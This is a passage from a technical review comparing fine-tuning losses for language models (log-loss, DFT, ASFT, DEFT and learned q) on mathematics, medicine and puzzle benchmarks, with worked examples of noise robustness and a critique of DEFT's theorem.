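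Some of the gain may come from how Li and colleagues measured accuracy. They sampled mathematics answers at temperature 1, where each token is a random draw from the model's predictions. A low q concentrates those predictions, as the escort distribution showed. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the model has a 1% chance at each position of drawing a token that ruins the solution. Only 13% of solutions would avoid such a token. If training cuts that chance to 0.1%, 82% would avoid one, although the model's most likely token may be unchanged at every position. A user could get much of this benefit without any training by lowering the temperature. On medicine and puzzles, where q = 0 had no clear lead, Li and colleagues used temperature 0. Sampling the q = 1 mathematics models at a lower temperature would show how much of the gap remains.

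Li and colleagues explain this by saying that long demonstrations are noisy. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they prove that the q = 0 loss improves accuracy faster than the log-loss at the first training step if the model is already good, and slower if the model is poor. A calculation for a single token shows where noise matters. Suppose the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.7, a wrong token 0.2 and a third token 0.1, and training can change each token's score independently. The table gives the rate at which one step changes the probability of the true token.

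| | q = 1 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstration contains the true token | +0.098 | +0.069 |
| The demonstration contains the wrong token | −0.252 | −0.050 |

If the label is right, the log-loss always makes faster progress, because its step is in the same direction as the q = 0 step but longer. The q = 0 loss has the advantage of doing less damage when the label is wrong, and in this example it comes out ahead once more than 13% of labels are wrong. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the log-loss step is 32,000 times as long as the q = 0 step whether the label is right or wrong, so the log-loss is the better choice unless nearly every label is wrong.

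To test the effect of noise, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 82% before training. After training on clean labels, it scored 95.0% at q = 1 and 93.4% at q = 0. With some labels corrupted, it scored 27.0% at q = 1 and 91.6% at q = 0. They describe the corruption as small, but a model that reproduces a small share of random errors still gives the right answer its highest probability. The fall to near guessing at q = 1 therefore suggests unstable training or heavier noise than they describe.

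Lin and Ie found that a milder change of q was enough to limit the damage from wrong labels on whole answers. They used FinQA, a dataset of questions about financial reports, and took the wrong answers from other questions. These wrong answers lowered performance by 6 to 7 points at q = 1, but by less than one point at q = 0.75. The q = 0.75 model trained on the corrupted data still did better than the q = 1 model trained on clean data.

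### Dynamic fine-tuning and its anchored version

DFT follows the gradient of the q = 0 loss on each token, so Wu and colleagues' experiments are a second test of q = 0. They used 100,000 examples from the same mathematics dataset.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
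| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

For the four models that both groups trained, the q = 0 results agree to within about a point. Wu and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1, so the agreement doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sharpening. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

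DFT also worked faster than SFT. On most benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with DFT passed SFT's best score within 10 to 20 steps, after seeing at most about 5,000 examples. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from so few examples, and more likely gets better at using what it already knows.

DFT is less dependable when the data contain facts that the model lacks. Zhu and colleagues tested it with and without their KL penalty, on medical questions with Llama-2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. They call the version with the penalty, which has a weight of 0.05, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). (The mathematics averages come from the five benchmark scores, since some of the printed averages are slightly off.)

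| | Medicine, 10,000 examples | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 examples | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.3 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 33.1 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 30.5 |

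On medicine, DFT trailed SFT until it had 100,000 examples, while ASFT was well ahead of both at every size. Adding the same penalty to SFT undid nearly all of SFT's gain, so the benefit comes from combining the penalty with DFT. On mathematics the penalty helped less, and with 30,000 examples it made no difference. ASFT keeps q at 0, so its medical gains come from something other than its position between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

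### Setting q for each token

Choosing q by subject is crude, because one solution can contain both familiar and unfamiliar steps. *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* proposes a method, SAFT, that moves adaptively between the log-loss and probability weighting, on the grounds that DFT hardly learns from unlikely tokens. Another method from 2026, Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), sets q at each position from the model's whole prediction:

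$$q = 1 - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and equals the chance that two independent draws from the prediction are the same token. q is near 0 when the prediction is confident and near 1 when it is spread out.

This rule treats targets with the same probability differently, depending on how concentrated the model's prediction is. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01. If the model spreads its prediction evenly over 100 tokens, q is 0.99 and the factor $p^{1-q}$ is 0.95, so DEFT learns the token almost as SFT would. If the model gives 0.95 to some other token, q is about 0.10 and the factor is only 0.016. DEFT thus treats a spread-out prediction as ignorance and a confident one as a conflict with the demonstration, in which case it largely keeps the model's prediction. This is sensible if the demonstration is wrong, but it also slows the correction of a confident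 mistake.

DEFT's developers tested it on seven models, using the same three kinds of task as Li and colleagues.

| Task | Model | q = 1 | q = 0 | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 10.8 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 32.1 | 30.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.5 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
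| | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.0 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.7 | 34.0 | 34.3 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0 | 43.0 |

DEFT is about as good as q = 0 on mathematics, and on medicine it has the best score for two of the four models. It avoids the worst choice in each domain, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which end of the range of q will suit the data.

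The least convincing result is DEFT's 43.0 on the puzzles against 0.8 for the log-loss, the largest gap reported. Li and colleagues got 35.2 with the same model and the same log-loss. DEFT behaves almost like the log-loss when the model is unsure, so it is hard to attribute a 42-point gap to the choice of q. All the puzzle scores in the table are close to multiples of 1/128, which is consistent with a test of only 128 puzzles.

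The value of q falls during training. With Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the average q fell from about 0.35 to near 0.05. On the unfamiliar material, it fell from about 0.96 to 0.55. DEFT automatically moves away from the likelihood end, at a pace that depends on how quickly the model becomes confident.

Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on a mix of general and mathematical examples averaged 24.0 with DEFT, 23.2 at q = 0 and 22.3 at q = 1. On the mathematics part alone, the q = 0 model scored a point higher than the DEFT model.

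### Learning q from the data

da Costa and Modenesi argue that q should be a trainable parameter, but warn that minimising the training loss over q fails. The q-loss is the integral of $u^{-q}$ from $p$ to 1. For any $u$ below 1, $u^{-q}$ grows with q, so lowering q always lowers the loss, whatever the data, and gradient descent will push q towards the lowest value allowed. For example, a label with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 at q = 1 and 0.9 at q = 0, although the model is equally wrong in both cases.

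Da Costa and Modenesi's own examples show this. In one, a small classifier started at q = 0.5 and ended at about 0.31 whether half the labels were wrong or none were. In another, on a network of linked items, q could range from 0.3 to 1.3 and fell to 0.32 with noisy labels and 0.38 with clean ones. They interpret the fall in q as the model learning a robust setting, but q would have fallen without any noise. Noise only speeds up the fall, because unlikely labels gain most from a lower q.

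A better method is to choose q by its results on separate data with clean labels. One experiment did this, with a mild preference for q = 1, for a small network that sorted points into three classes, and averaged the results over eight runs.

| Share of wrong labels | Chosen q | Accuracy at q = 1 | Accuracy at the chosen q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 85.1% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 68.5% | 76.6% |
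| 40% | 0.08 | 53.2% | 64.8% |

The chosen q falls as the noise grows, as it should. With clean labels, accuracy is nearly the same over a wide range of q, so the value of 0.33 means little. The table compares the chosen q only with q = 1, so it doesn't show whether learning q is better than fixing it at a low value. Selecting q also requires trustworthy labels, which may be scarce where noise is a problem.

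DEFT avoids the degenerate solution because it treats q as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the gradient also flowed through q, the model could lower its loss just by becoming more confident.

### A theorem about a different loss

DEFT includes a theorem that the lowest possible expected loss on a token equals the Tsallis entropy of the true distribution, with order 2 − q. The argument relies on the true distribution minimizing the expected loss.

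When q is below 1, predicting the true token probabilities does not in general minimise the q-loss, as the escort minimiser implies. Suppose two tokens have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is 1 − p. Predicting those probabilities gives an average loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while putting all the probability on the first token gives only 0.2.

The current version of the proof avoids the error by using the Tsallis score, the proper loss introduced earlier, in place of the q-loss. At q = 0 the score for an observed token $y$ is

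$$1 - 2\pi_y + \sum_v \pi_v^2$$

Predicting the true distribution, 0.8 and 0.2, now gives an expected loss of 0.32, which is its Tsallis entropy of order 2. Putting all the probability on the first token gives a higher expected loss of 0.4.

The corrected theorem holds, but DEFT doesn't train on the Tsallis score. It uses the gradient of the plain q-loss, which lacks the term that removes the sharpening. The measured results do not depend on the theorem, because the algorithm uses only the formula for q and the factor $p^{1-q}$.

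What DEFT does with competing labels follows from its gradient. If two tokens follow the same text with shares of 80% and 20%, training keeps favouring the first as long as

$$q \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} < \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39$$

When the model divides all its probability between these two tokens, DEFT's q equals $2\pi_1\pi_2$ and the left side never exceeds 0.45, so the first token's probability rises to 1. With a fixed q of 0.5, it would stop at 94%. Under DEFT, the probability of any token whose share of the data is above about 61% also rises to 1.
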